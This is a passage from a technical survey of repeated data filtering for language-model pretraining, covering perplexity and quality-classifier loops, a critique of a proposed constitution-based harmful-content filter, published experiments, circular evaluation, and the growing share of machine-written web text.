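Each percentile cut removes documents, but a fixed scorer ranks the remaining ones in the same order. Starting with 1,000 documents and repeatedly keeping the lower-perplexity half leaves 500, then 250, then 125, the same 125 that a single cut to the lowest 12.5% would keep. The same is true of keeping the higher-perplexity half or the middle half. Three cuts to the middle half leave percentiles 43.75 to 56.25 of the original ranking.

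Repeating a fixed filter therefore has the same effect as filtering once at a stricter selection rate, and it carries the risks of overly strict filtering that Gao found. Five rounds that each keep half of the remaining text would leave 3.1% of the pool, almost as little as in Meng and colleagues' unsuccessful test.

### How retraining narrows the selection

When a new scorer is trained on the filtered pool, a document's rank can change because similar documents were removed. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 posts about pottery glazes, and low selection removes the 700 with the highest perplexities. The next scorer's training data includes only the other 300, so it predicts the vocabulary of glazing less well than the first scorer did. Some posts that passed the first round may therefore fail the second.

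A simple calculation shows how this can build up. It is an invented illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a corpus is 60% recipes and 40% poems, and a model trained on it gives recipes a probability of 0.6 and poems 0.4. Each round multiplies the share of each kind by the current model's probability for it, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If recipes have share p, their next share is

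p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

In the first round, recipes get 0.36 and poems 0.16, so the recipes' share rises to 0.36/0.52, or 69%. The next model trains on this mixture and weights recipes more heavily. The table compares this with a fixed scorer, which weights recipes 0.6 and poems 0.4 in every round, and with a retrained scorer whose selection is combined with an equal amount of raw text in each new mix.

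| Round | Retrained scorer | Fixed scorer | Retrained scorer, half raw text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 84% | 71% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 73% |
| Long run | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The ratio of recipes to poems starts at 1.5. In each round, a fixed scorer multiplies the ratio by 1.5, while a retrained one squares it. Both eventually leave only recipes, but the retrained scorer reaches 99.8% recipes in four rounds, while the fixed one takes 15. If the team can only delete text, a pool that started with 600 recipes and 400 poems has one poem left at 99.8%.

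Retraining also makes the result depend on small differences in the starting mix. The fixed scorer favours recipes whatever the corpus contains, but the retrained one favours whichever kind of text is more common. Recipes that start at 51% of the corpus reach 99.4% after seven rounds. If poems had started at 51%, the recipes would have almost disappeared instead.

When half the training text is raw, the recipes' share settles at 75%, because the scorer's selection is then 90% recipes and the raw half is 60% recipes. Poems become less common but do not disappear.

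The direction of this drift is more believable than its speed. A model's perplexity on poems depends on how hard they are to predict as well as how many it has seen, and removing a third of the poems doesn't cut the probability it gives them by a third. Real filters also usually cut at a threshold instead of reweighting whole categories. The illustration best fits a filter that keeps low-perplexity text using a scorer trained on the same pool, since that filter favors text that resembles what the scorer has already seen.

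More general theory gives similar results. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied people who pick their favourites from a model's output, which then becomes its next training set. If they choose from very many candidates, the probability of an item x changes each round by

pₙ₊₁(x) = pₙ(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over pₙ)

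where r(x) measures how much people like the item. When their tastes stay fixed, as in the fixed-scorer column, small differences compound. An item whose weight is 10% higher than another's gains on it by a factor of 2.6 in ten rounds and 117 in fifty. Eventually only the highest-scoring items are left. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing in real data every round keeps the drift within bounds.

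A retrained scorer is closer to the case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), where people's tastes move towards whatever the model shows them. Without outside data, any item with a large enough early lead takes over completely. With a large enough share of outside data, the system always ends in the same state, wherever it started.

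The recipes and poems behave the same way. With only 10% raw text in the mix, recipes that start at 60% settle at about 96%. But if the first model trains on a skewed sample with 45% recipes, their share falls to about 6%. With half raw text, recipes settle at 75% from either starting point. A little raw text therefore keeps the minority kind from vanishing, but it takes more to prevent a skewed first sample from determining which kind becomes the minority.

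### Why high selection drifts towards noise

High selection favors text that the model predicts badly, so it has the opposite effect. If each kind of text in the illustration is weighted by the other's probability, recipes get 0.6 × 0.4 and poems get 0.4 × 0.6, so their shares are equal after one round and stay equal. High selection corrects itself as long as the model can learn both kinds, because rare text becomes easier to predict once there is more of it in the training set.

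Even repeated training on similar text doesn't make random strings and garbled scans much easier to predict. Suppose they make up 2% of the pool and always rank in the top half by perplexity. A nested loop that keeps the top half doubles their share each round, so they make up 64% of the text after five rounds and all of it after six. Ankner and colleagues got good results from one round of high selection on the Pile, but because noise can accumulate this way, their result is no reason to expect the same from five rounds.

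Selecting from the raw pool each round would keep the noise at 4%, but the rest of the selection might alternate between kinds of text. If the first selection is mostly poems, the next scorer will assign lower perplexity to poems and higher perplexity to recipes, so the filter may select recipes. The corpus would then change each round without necessarily improving.

Retraining gives some help in distinguishing hard text from noise, because hard text should become easier to predict with more training and noise should not. A team can't see this difference in a single perplexity score, so it would have to keep rejected documents and compare each document's scores across rounds.

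### Young's proposal for harmful text

The loop that Young proposes for removing harmful content is nested, with a retrained scorer and an absolute cut-off. It doesn't use perplexity. A model judges each document against a constitution, which is a written set of principles about what content is acceptable. The rule is

Cₙ₊₁ = all documents d in Cₙ for which Score(Mₙ, d, φ) < τ

where Mₙ is the model trained on Cₙ, φ is the constitution and τ is the threshold. A higher score means that the document is more harmful.

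The proposal builds on evidence that one round of such filtering works. Young cites research at Anthropic in which removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its general performance. Young suggests that the first model might catch slurs and explicit instructions for violence, and that the second, having trained on less of this material, might judge subtler cases better. Young reports no experiments.

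The proposal includes three mathematical results. The first, that the loop converges, is correct but weak. The second, that harmful content decays exponentially, depends on a doubtful assumption. The third, that the loss of useful text has a limit, is false as stated.

### Convergence and self-consistency

Repeated filtering converges to a fixed selection, because each round can only remove documents and a finite set can't shrink forever.

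The convergence proof needs no assumption about the model or the constitution, so almost nothing about the result follows from it. It also applies to a loop that discards documents at random. After 30 rounds, a percentile filter that halves the corpus each round has converged, but it has reduced a billion documents to about one.

Young also states that convergence takes at most as many rounds as there are documents. This assumes that once a round removes nothing, no later round will remove anything. But training is partly random, for example in the order of the text, so a new model trained on the same corpus might reject a document that the previous model accepted. The corpus still settles eventually, but the number of rounds can exceed Young's limit. Even if the limit held, it would be too high to be useful for a corpus of a billion documents.

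The loop ends with what Young calls a self-consistent corpus, meaning that a model trained on it scores every document in it below the threshold. An empty corpus meets this definition because it contains no document that could fail. So does a corpus of propaganda, if a model trained on it scores all of the propaganda below the threshold. Young acknowledges that the method guarantees self-consistency but not agreement with human values.

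According to Young, the loop finds the largest self-consistent corpus reachable from the starting one. This is unproven, and it can be false if "reachable" covers any selection from the pool. Suppose a pool contains 900 ordinary documents, 60 extremist rants and 40 careful discussions of extremism. In the first model's training data, the vocabulary of extremism appears mostly in rants, so the model rejects the discussions too. The loop then stops at 900 documents. A model trained on the 900 and the discussions might have accepted all 940, which would make a larger self-consistent corpus. The loop can't find that corpus because it deleted the discussions in the same round as the rants.

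### The decay of harmful and useful text

If each round removes a fraction p of the harmful content that remains, the fraction left after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 50% a round, five rounds leave 3.1%. Young argues that the models don't need to improve, since a filter of constant quality already gives exponential decay.

The formula is correct, but a filter of constant quality doesn't necessarily remove the same fraction of harmful documents on each pass. Suppose a fixed scorer catches 80% of them. The remaining 20% are the ones it misses, so a second pass catches none. To remove 80% again, the next model would have to make different mistakes. Retraining may change which mistakes it makes, but models trained on nearly the same text with the same constitution will probably miss many of the same documents.

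Repeated filtering also compounds the loss of good text removed by mistake. If each round loses 20% of it, only 33% remains after five rounds. Even a much more accurate filter becomes less efficient with each round. Suppose a pool has 100 harmful documents and 9,900 good ones, and each round removes half of the harmful documents and 5% of the good ones. The first round removes about 10 good documents for every harmful one, and the second removes about 19.

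| Round | Harmful documents removed | Good documents removed | Good removed per harmful one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 495 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 447 | 36 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 403 | 129 |

Whether the fifth round is worthwhile depends on how much damage three harmful documents can do. It might be worthwhile if they contain instructions for making a weapon, but it is hard to justify for the ordinary junk that perplexity filters target.

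### Where the capability bound fails

The last theorem concerns how much useful text the loop can lose. Let H be the harmful documents, U the useful ones, and B those that are both, such as chemistry texts that could help either a student or a poisoner. S is the fraction of harmful documents removed, and K is the fraction of useful documents kept. For any selection from the corpus, the theorem states that

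K ≥ 1 − S × |B| / |U|

where the bars denote the number of documents in a set.

A small example contradicts the bound. Suppose there are 10 harmful documents and 100 useful ones, and 5 documents belong to both groups. A filter that removes exactly those 5 removes half of the harmful documents, so S = 0.5. According to the bound, at least 1 − 0.5 × 5/100, or 97.5%, of the useful documents should remain, but only 95% do.

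The proof mishandles the worst case. Young first assumes that all the removed documents come from B, then multiplies their number by |B|/|H|, the share of harmful documents that are also useful. The multiplication would be right if the filter removed a typical mixture of harmful documents, but in the worst case all the removed documents are useful.

The bound also ignores harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake. Deleting the entire corpus gives S = 1 and K = 0, yet the formula promises that 95% of the useful text survives. A corrected version is

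K ≥ 1 − ( min(S × |H|, |B|) + E ) / |U|

where E is the number of useful, harmless documents removed. In the first example, E is 0 and the bound is 95%, exactly what remains. The general idea behind the theorem survives, since a filter that makes no mistakes does little damage when few documents are both harmful and useful. But E is the quantity that grows with every round, and no theorem about the overlap can limit it.

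### Reweighting instead of deleting

Young also describes a gentler version in which the model compares pairs of documents and judges which is better to learn from. The method then multiplies each document's chance of appearing in training by its win rate, the share of comparisons it won. Documents with both good and bad uses could stay in the corpus at a low weight, so the model would still learn something from them.

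Reweighting documents by win rate is gentle only for a few rounds. Suppose two documents start with equal weights and have win rates of 60% and 40% in every round. The first has 7.6 times the weight of the second after five rounds, and more than 3,000 times after twenty. Ferbach and colleagues analysed this process, and Young notes the mathematical similarity.

The reweighting stops when all the remaining documents have equal win rates, which is true of a corpus with only one document. Wei and colleagues prove that in their model, without outside data, the process can end with only one item left, and it could be any item. A team that wanted to preserve variety would have to stop early, set a minimum weight or keep adding raw text.

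### The case for trying the loop

The flaws in the theorems don't show that the loop would fail. Young argues that diminishing returns are no reason to stop at one round. If the first round removes 80% of the harmful content and the second removes half of the rest, together they remove 90%. Young suggests running five to ten rounds with a medium-sized model, which would be cheap by the standards of pretraining research, and expects the result to be worth publishing whatever it is.

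A single round of filtering with a stricter threshold might also remove 90% of the harmful content, without retraining. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers could compare the loop with a single stricter round that keeps the same amount of text, and measure how much harmful and useful text remains after each.

The main uncertainty is whether a model can recognise harmful text after training on a corpus without it. Young lists this as a limitation, since the filter might get worse each round and the loop might stall or drift. Discussions of harmful content might remain in the corpus and teach the model enough to recognise it. Young also suggests that overtly harmful material would be anomalous to a model trained on clean text, which would itself be a useful signal.

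That last argument amounts to filtering by perplexity, and it has the same weakness, since good text of an unfamiliar kind also has high perplexity. If the loop removes such text by mistake, similar text will have even higher perplexity under the next model. Written principles could correct for this, but only if the model applies them to the document's content and not to how unusual it looks.

Young adds that a vague constitution would produce a corpus with the same flaws, and that successive models might interpret the same words differently. In one invented example, the first model gives a document a harmfulness score of 0.4 and keeps it, and the second gives it 0.6 and removes it. The scores alone don't show whether the second model noticed something the first missed or applied a different standard.

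### Iterated learning with a filter

Cognitive scientists study a related process called iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from examples that the previous learner produced. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if the learners follow Bayes' rule, the chain converges to their prior, the beliefs they held before seeing any examples. The data that started the chain eventually stop having any effect. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies this result to language models trained on their own output.

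Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, added a filter to the chain. They were interested in recommender systems, which learn from people's reactions to items that the system itself chose to show. In their model, the chance that the next learner sees an item x is

p(x | h) = (1 − ε) × p_seen(x | h) + ε × q(x)

where h is the current learner's hypothesis, p_seen is the filter's choice based on that hypothesis, q is an unbiased sample of the world, and ε is the weight given to that sample. Suppose the learner gives three items probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being relevant. The filter shows them in those proportions, which is 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. If half of the examples come from an unbiased sample instead, the figures become 42%, 33% and 25%.

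Nasraoui and Shafto conclude that iterated learning with such a filter converges to a mixture of the learner's prior and the filter's bias. Repetition therefore doesn't average out that bias. But the bias term depends on the learners' current beliefs, so the equation doesn't predict the outcome of a particular loop. Nasraoui and Shafto call the model preliminary.

Their analysis also explains why some mistakes are permanent. If the system wrongly predicts that an item is relevant, it shows the item and can learn from the reaction. If it wrongly predicts that an item is irrelevant, it never shows the item, so it gets no reaction to learn from. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) reports later simulations in which this blind spot covered 4% of the relevant items in artificial data and 75% in a set of film ratings.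 Choosing the items with the least certain predictions, which is closer to high selection, doesn't solve the problem. In the theoretical model, this method also concentrates on an ever more extreme part of the data.

A filter with fixed standards can limit the prior's influence without removing it. Ren, Guo and colleagues prove in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that, under their assumptions, the chain settles on a hypothesis with the highest prior probability among those the filter allows. If two hypotheses are both acceptable, the chain can lose one entirely even if its prior probability was only slightly lower. They suggest stopping early or continuing to add examples of whichever hypothesis is disappearing.

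The filter's own errors also matter when filtering is repeated. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple statistical model that repeatedly retrains on its own output after a fixed verifier has removed implausible examples. The model's estimates can improve at first, but in the long run they converge to the value the verifier is centred on, even if that value is wrong. For example, if the true value is 2.0, the model starts at 1.5 and the verifier is centred on 2.3, the estimate may pass close to 2.0 but ends at 2.3. Making the verifier stricter changes only how fast the estimate gets there.

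These results apply only partly to corpus filtering. In most of them, each learner produces the next learner's examples, whereas a corpus filter selects from existing text and can't introduce a pattern that the pool lacks. However, the recommender system gets new reactions from people to the items it shows, while a self-filtering loop gets no feedback on the documents it selects unless the team checks them. Without those checks, even documents selected by mistake go undetected. The closest equivalent of the unbiased sample is raw text added back in each round, which lets later models train on documents that earlier ones rejected.

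## Experiments with repeated filtering

No team appears to have published an experiment in which it filtered pretraining text by perplexity, retrained the scorer on the result and filtered again. Young wrote that all existing filtering work made a single pass, and asked researchers with more computing power to test repeated filtering. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways for models to take part in their own training, and still treats the repeated refinement of web filters as a future possibility.

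The closest experiments all differ from that loop in important ways, because they filter captioned images, labelled images or model-written text, or use a quality classifier instead of perplexity.

### Four rounds on images and captions

Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a retrained model selects better data. They used CLIP, a kind of model that converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and learns to make the lists similar when the image and caption match. Their filter scored each image-caption pair by that similarity. A low score suggests the caption doesn't describe the image.

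The raw pool held 11.49 million pairs from the web. The team trained a model on the whole pool for 12.8 million samples (counting repeats) and used that model to score the pool. They then trained a new model from scratch on the best-scoring 30%, for the same number of samples, and used it to score the whole pool for the next round. The results below are averages over 38 tasks, with the standard deviation across three runs.

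| Model | Training data | Samples seen | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | Whole pool | 12.8 million | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| Round 2 | 30% chosen by round 1 | 12.8 million | 14.6 ± 0.4 |
| Round 3 | 30% chosen by round 2 | 12.8 million | 15.4 ± 0.3 |
| Round 4 | 30% chosen by round 3 | 12.8 million | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
| Outside filter | 30% chosen by OpenAI's CLIP | 12.8 million | 15.8 ± 0.2 |
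| Longer training | Whole pool | 51.2 million | 18.4 ± 0.9 |

Repeated filtering helped here. The models in rounds 2 and 3 both trained on 30% of the pool, so a stricter cut can't explain the improvement between them. By round 4 the gain had shrunk to 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. By then the loop had nearly matched the selection made by OpenAI's CLIP, a larger and stronger model.

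Every round selected from the whole pool, so a pair that one model rejected could return in the next round. These results therefore don't support nested selection, in which each round selects only from the pairs kept in the previous one. At the same selection rate, nested selection would have left only 2.7% of the pool, or about 310,000 pairs, for round 4.

The last row of the table is the main argument against the loop. Four rounds of training used 51.2 million samples in total and raised the score by 2.1 points. A single model trained on the same number of samples from the unfiltered pool gained 4.9 points. The loop looks better if many later models can reuse its selection, because the compute used to make it is then spread across them. Even then, a team might get an equally good scorer by training one model on the whole pool for longer and filtering once. Nicolicioiu and colleagues didn't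 make that comparison.

### Why selected data helps short runs and hurts long ones

Starting again each round wastes the earlier training, so the main version of the method keeps training one model and gives the selected pairs double weight. The next table compares this version with other uses of the same pool, all with 102.4 million samples. ImageNet is a standard test of recognising what a photograph shows.

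| Training data | Average of 38 tasks | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole pool | 19.0 ± 1.1 | 9.0 ± 0.1 |
| Only the 30% chosen by OpenAI's CLIP | 17.3 ± 0.9 | 7.3 ± 0.2 |
| That 30% mixed with the whole pool | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 9.8 ± 0.0 |
| Self-filtering, best 30% doubled | 19.2 ± 1.1 | 9.6 ± 0.1 |
| Self-filtering, best 40% doubled | 19.5 ± 1.0 | 9.4 ± 0.1 |
| New model on the loop's final mix (30%) | 19.7 ± 0.9 | 9.9 ± 0.1 |

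Mixing scores 0.6 points higher on average than the whole pool, but this difference is well within the error ranges, so the averages alone don't establish that mixing helps. The ImageNet scores vary much less between runs and show the same pattern more clearly.

Training only on the pairs chosen by OpenAI's CLIP beat training on the whole pool by 2.3 points after 12.8 million samples, but was 1.7 points behind after 102.4 million. A model sees few examples in a short run, so it gains from seeing well-matched ones. With more training, it can also learn from the rest of the pool, and it has less left to learn from the selected pairs.

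Repetition probably accounts for part of the reversal. The short run went through the selected pairs 3.7 times and the long run about 30 times, compared with 1.1 and 8.9 times for the whole pool. As a rough estimate, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text implies that restricting training to the selected pairs reduced the short run's equivalent fresh data by only 6%, but the long run's by 42%. The formula may not hold for images.

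The examples that the selection leaves out also matter. OpenAI's CLIP does poorly on things that appeared after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle, so a filter based on it may discard the examples a new model could learn about them from. A mix that includes the whole pool keeps these examples. Mohri and colleagues found a similar reversal with text, where unfiltered data overtook filtered data once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough.

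Two further results suggest that the loop found better data. A new model trained from scratch on the final mix did at least as well as the model trained on the changing mixes, so the benefit didn't depend on the order of the data. The team also used the finished model to select from 12.8 million pairs it hadn't been trained on. A model trained on the resulting mix scored 8.6% on ImageNet, versus 7.4% for one trained on all the pairs.

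Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not count the compute spent on scoring, and their largest pool had 128 million image-caption pairs, which is small by current standards. There is also reason to expect less from perplexity, because a perplexity scorer has only the text, while an image provides some evidence of whether its caption is accurate that is independent of the caption's wording.

### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

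*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) studied a loop closer to low selection. In each round, a model computes its loss on every example in the full dataset, and the next model trains on the fixed share with the lowest losses. The method relies on the observation that models usually fit clean examples before bad ones.

For linear regression with some corrupted outputs, they proved that the distance between the estimated parameters and the true ones satisfies

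distance after the next round ≤ κ × current distance + noise terms

where κ is at most 1/2. Apart from the noise, a distance of 8 would therefore fall to 4, then 2, then 1. The proof requires enough examples for the number of parameters and a clean share above some threshold. The loop must also keep a smaller share of the data than the share that is clean. If ordinary measurement noise is large, some error remains however much data there is.

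When the dataset mixes several valid patterns, the loop can converge to one of them if the starting model is close enough to that pattern relative to the others. The mathematics doesn't determine which pattern is the good one, since that depends on what the researchers want.

The method worked well on images of handwritten digits when many labels were consistently wrong, for example when all the mislabelled images of one digit had the same wrong label. The table gives test accuracy. The normal loop kept a share of the data 5 percentage points below the share that was clean, and the stricter loop kept a share 15 points below it.

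| Clean share | No filter | One round | Five rounds | Five rounds, stricter | Clean examples only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 66.7% | 74.3% | 85.0% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| 70% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| 90% | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 90.6% | 93.2% |

Repeated filtering gave large gains on the dirtiest data and almost none on data that was already 90% clean, where the stricter loop did worse than no filter. Developers usually apply perplexity filters after rules and deduplication have removed much of the junk. They don't know what share of the remaining text is good, so they could easily set the selection rate too low without noticing.

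Another experiment used unlabelled images, 70% of them digits and 30% clothing. A model learned to generate images, and the loop kept the training images that best fitted what the model had learned. Over five rounds, digits made up 78%, 79%, 86%, 92% and 97% of the selection. Shen and Sanghavi counted this as a success because they had defined the clothing as bad data. But the loop selected images only by how well they fitted the model, so it might have removed the clothing even if somebody had wanted to keep it. This is the drift towards the majority that the recipes and poems illustrated, measured here in a trained model.

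The length of training also affects the scores. When Shen and Sanghavi planted altered images in a dataset, models whose training was stopped early were good at detecting them, but fully trained models were not, probably because they had learned to fit the altered images too. Marion and colleagues showed with barely trained text scorers that training can also be stopped too early.

### Keeping what the model finds hard to predict

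Of these experiments, the one in *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) used the score closest to perplexity. In each of six rounds, a language model with 8 billion parameters wrote 80 documents, a filter kept 40, and the model continued training on those. One filter kept the documents with the highest entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. Entropy is an average over all the tokens the model might have chosen, while perplexity depends only on the tokens that occurred, but the two usually rank documents similarly.

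After six rounds, filtering by entropy had increased the number of distinct three-word sequences by 7% and the vocabulary by 4%, compared with random selection. Neither difference was statistically significant. A filter that measured repetition directly from the text, without a model, increased them by 42% and 30%.

Before fine-tuning, the model's entropy was nearly constant for documents on the same topic but varied by up to 7 bits between topics. Ranking by entropy therefore mostly selected topics the model had learned less well, not documents with more varied wording. The same can happen when a perplexity filter ranks code, papers and web pages together.

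The contrast between the filters is less striking than it looks from the percentages. The text-only filter had an advantage because it selected against repetition, which is what the tests measured. Mitchell also ran only one chain of models for each filter, so the significance tests account for variation between documents but not between runs of the experiment.

### Language-model pipelines that retrain their filters

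Some developers retrain their text filters in rounds, but these filters are quality classifiers rather than perplexity filters. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest results by round in *Ultra-FineWeb*. They trained a fastText classifier on examples of good text and random raw text, used its predictions to choose examples for a second classifier, and did the same for a third. To compare the classifiers, they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of the text each classifier selected, then averaged each model's scores on nine English benchmarks.

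| Filter | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 42.3 |
| First classifier | 44.8 |
| Second classifier | 45.9 |
| Third classifier | 45.7 |

The first round gave most of the gain. Nearly half of the second round's 1.05-point improvement came from one benchmark, CommonSenseQA, and the third round brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of the original examples matters more than repeated refinement. Keeping only the text that several classifiers had all selected raised the score to 46.3, so it helped more than the third round. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes models designed for personal devices, nevertheless credits iteration with making its classifier more precise and stable.

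Other pipelines use repetition to find text that the filter missed. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched 40 billion web pages for mathematics. Their first classifier missed many pages because its training examples were too similar to one another. The team looked for websites where it had collected more than 10% of the pages, and people marked which sections of those sites contained mathematics. The team then added the missed pages from those sections to the training examples for the next classifier.

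After four rounds, the corpus had 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on it solved 23.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 14.3% after training on the best of three existing corpora. Shao and colleagues don't give results for each round, so the comparison doesn't show how much the repetition contributed. *OpenCoder* (2024) describes a similar three-round search for pages about code, in which the team added question pages from the programming site Stack Overflow that the classifier had wrongly rejected.

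Both searches corrected the classifier's blind spots with information from outside it, which a classifier trained only on its own selections would lack. *MegaMath* (2025), another mathematics corpus, developed its first classifier on a single web crawl. Because this could reinforce biases, it drew samples from every crawl for the second round. The classifier had also scored above 90% on test pages similar to its training examples, but those scores did not reflect its real performance, so *MegaMath* also tested it on textbooks, Wikipedia, research papers and a question-and-answer site.

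Retraining the filter can also be the wrong fix. In *Every Sample Matters* (2025), a paper on a code model, the developers retrained a classifier after poor first results, but inspection still showed too little improvement. They found that the quality of text extraction significantly affected the results, and a better filter can't restore text damaged in extraction.

A team can also use one generation of models to filter data for the next. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described its quality requirements to Llama 2's chat model and had it judge whether web documents met them. Meta then trained a smaller classifier on those judgments to score documents at scale. Meta built separate classifiers the same way to find code and mathematical reasoning.

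This is a single step between generations, not a test of a self-filtering loop. Llama 2 labeled text using written requirements rather than perplexity, and the Llama 3 report doesn't compare Llama 3 with an otherwise identical model trained without those labels. Young notes that nobody has systematically studied this kind of filtering. A bias could pass from model to model if each generation chose the next one's data, but the report doesn't measure this.

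### When the scorer also judges the result

Evaluation is circular when the same scorer selects the data and judges whether the selection worked. For example, a team that repeatedly filters for low-perplexity text might report that the corpus's average perplexity falls after each round. This drop would be almost guaranteed, because the filter removed the high-perplexity text and the new scorer trained on what remained.

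Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, shows how this can happen across a whole field. It scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data for language models and 61 used it to evaluate models. Researchers also trained other toxicity classifiers on its labels and then tested them against its scores.

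The service had known biases. In Jigsaw's early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later researchers found that it flagged African American English too often. Suppose it wrongly flags 100 harmless posts in a dialect along with 100 abusive posts, and a developer removes all 200. A model trained on the rest will produce less abuse and less of the dialect. If the developer then measures the model's toxicity with the same service, both changes will count as improvements. Testing how well the model understands the dialect would show that the second change is a loss.

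The service also changed over time. When researchers rescored a set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A self-filtering loop has the same problem because its scorer changes every round.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend keeping a measuring tool separate from whatever it evaluates. Their account of how errors grow through the cycle comes from a literature review, and they did not measure the size of the effect. But the process is circular however large the effect is, because a scorer can't detect a mistake it makes the same way both times.

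### Safeguards for a repeated filter

The safest design is to score the raw pool again in every round, so that a better scorer can recover text that an earlier one rejected. By the earlier estimate for a 125-million-parameter scorer, five full rounds over a trillion tokens would take about 1,750 H100 hours, while a nested loop that halves the text each round would take just under 700. The extra compute is small compared with training a large model.

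The training data for both the scorer and the final model should include unfiltered text, especially if the final model will train for a long time. Nobody has established the right proportion of unfiltered text, so a team would have to compare several proportions using small models.

Before the first round, the team should set aside a random sample of the raw pool for testing and never train on it. The average loss on this sample will tend to rise even if the filter works, so the team should also measure the loss on each kind of text separately. Suppose forum posts make up 5% of the sample and their loss rises from 2.9 to 3.5 while everything else stays the same. The overall average rises by only 0.03, which is easy to dismiss even though the model is getting much worse at forum posts. The team still needs benchmarks and spot-checks.

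The team should also track the share of each subject, language and source in the selection, using a fixed classifier that plays no part in the filtering. It should compare these shares with both the raw pool and the previous round. A subject that loses a fifth of its share each round may not cause alarm in any one of them, but after five it has lost two-thirds. Counts of distinct words and phrases can reveal a loss of variety within a subject if the samples are the same size. A person should also interpret the counts, because garbled text contains many distinct words too.

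A stopping rule should be based on a result that the scorer doesn't determine. Shao and colleagues stopped when nearly 98% of the fourth round's data had already appeared in the third. This is a sensible way to save effort, but repeated filtering can also settle on a bad selection. Trial training is a better test. Wang and colleagues mixed candidate text into the last 10 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model's training. This took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

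For example, a team could decide in advance to stop when a round's gain is less than twice its standard error, or when any subject falls below half its original share. In the four-round image experiment, the gains in rounds 2, 3 and 4 were 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points, with standard errors of about 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25. The rule would have accepted the models from rounds 2 and 3 and stopped at round 4. The team should also train one model on the raw pool with the loop's entire compute budget, because the image loop passed every round-by-round test until the last but still scored 2.8 points lower than such a model.

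## Repeated filtering when the web contains machine-written text

Repeatedly filtering an existing corpus can only remove text from it, but the web also gains text written by language models. People publish this text, crawlers collect it, and a filter scores it for the next model's training. This creates a feedback loop even for a team that filters once per model, because earlier models wrote part of the raw text it filters.

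### The machine-written share of the web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of pages in Common Crawl in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, ran detection software on them and corrected for the software's errors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

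Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of machine writing on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. That figure is simply the share of pages that one detector flagged. Some of the gap between the two studies may exist because Visokay and colleagues adjusted for pages their detectors missed and left out pages with under 500 characters of text. Counting only English pages doesn't explain the lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found more machine-written text in English than in other languages.

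The share is much higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of machine writing on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center team's methodology.

Machine-written text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues put its share at 27.5% on the sites with the weakest links to the rest of the web and 11.6% on the best connected sites. A team could therefore avoid some of it by choosing well-linked sites, but in Li and colleagues' comparison that filter gave worse results than no filter. Their pool of text dated from before 2023, so the result might differ today. Mohri and colleagues used the same pool, which they expect contains little machine-written text, so their finding that unfiltered text eventually gives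 better results is weak evidence about today's web.

### Why machine-written text scores low

A language model generates each token according to the probabilities it computes. Perplexity is calculated from the same probabilities, so a model's own text tends to have low perplexity when that model scores it.

Suppose a model gives four possible next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. People writing in this context choose the four words 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the time. The table shows the model's average score for text from different writers.

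| How the writer chooses words | Average bits per word | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As people do | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| By the model's probabilities | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| By the model's probabilities, at temperature 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.6 |
| Always the most probable word | 1.00 | 2.0 |

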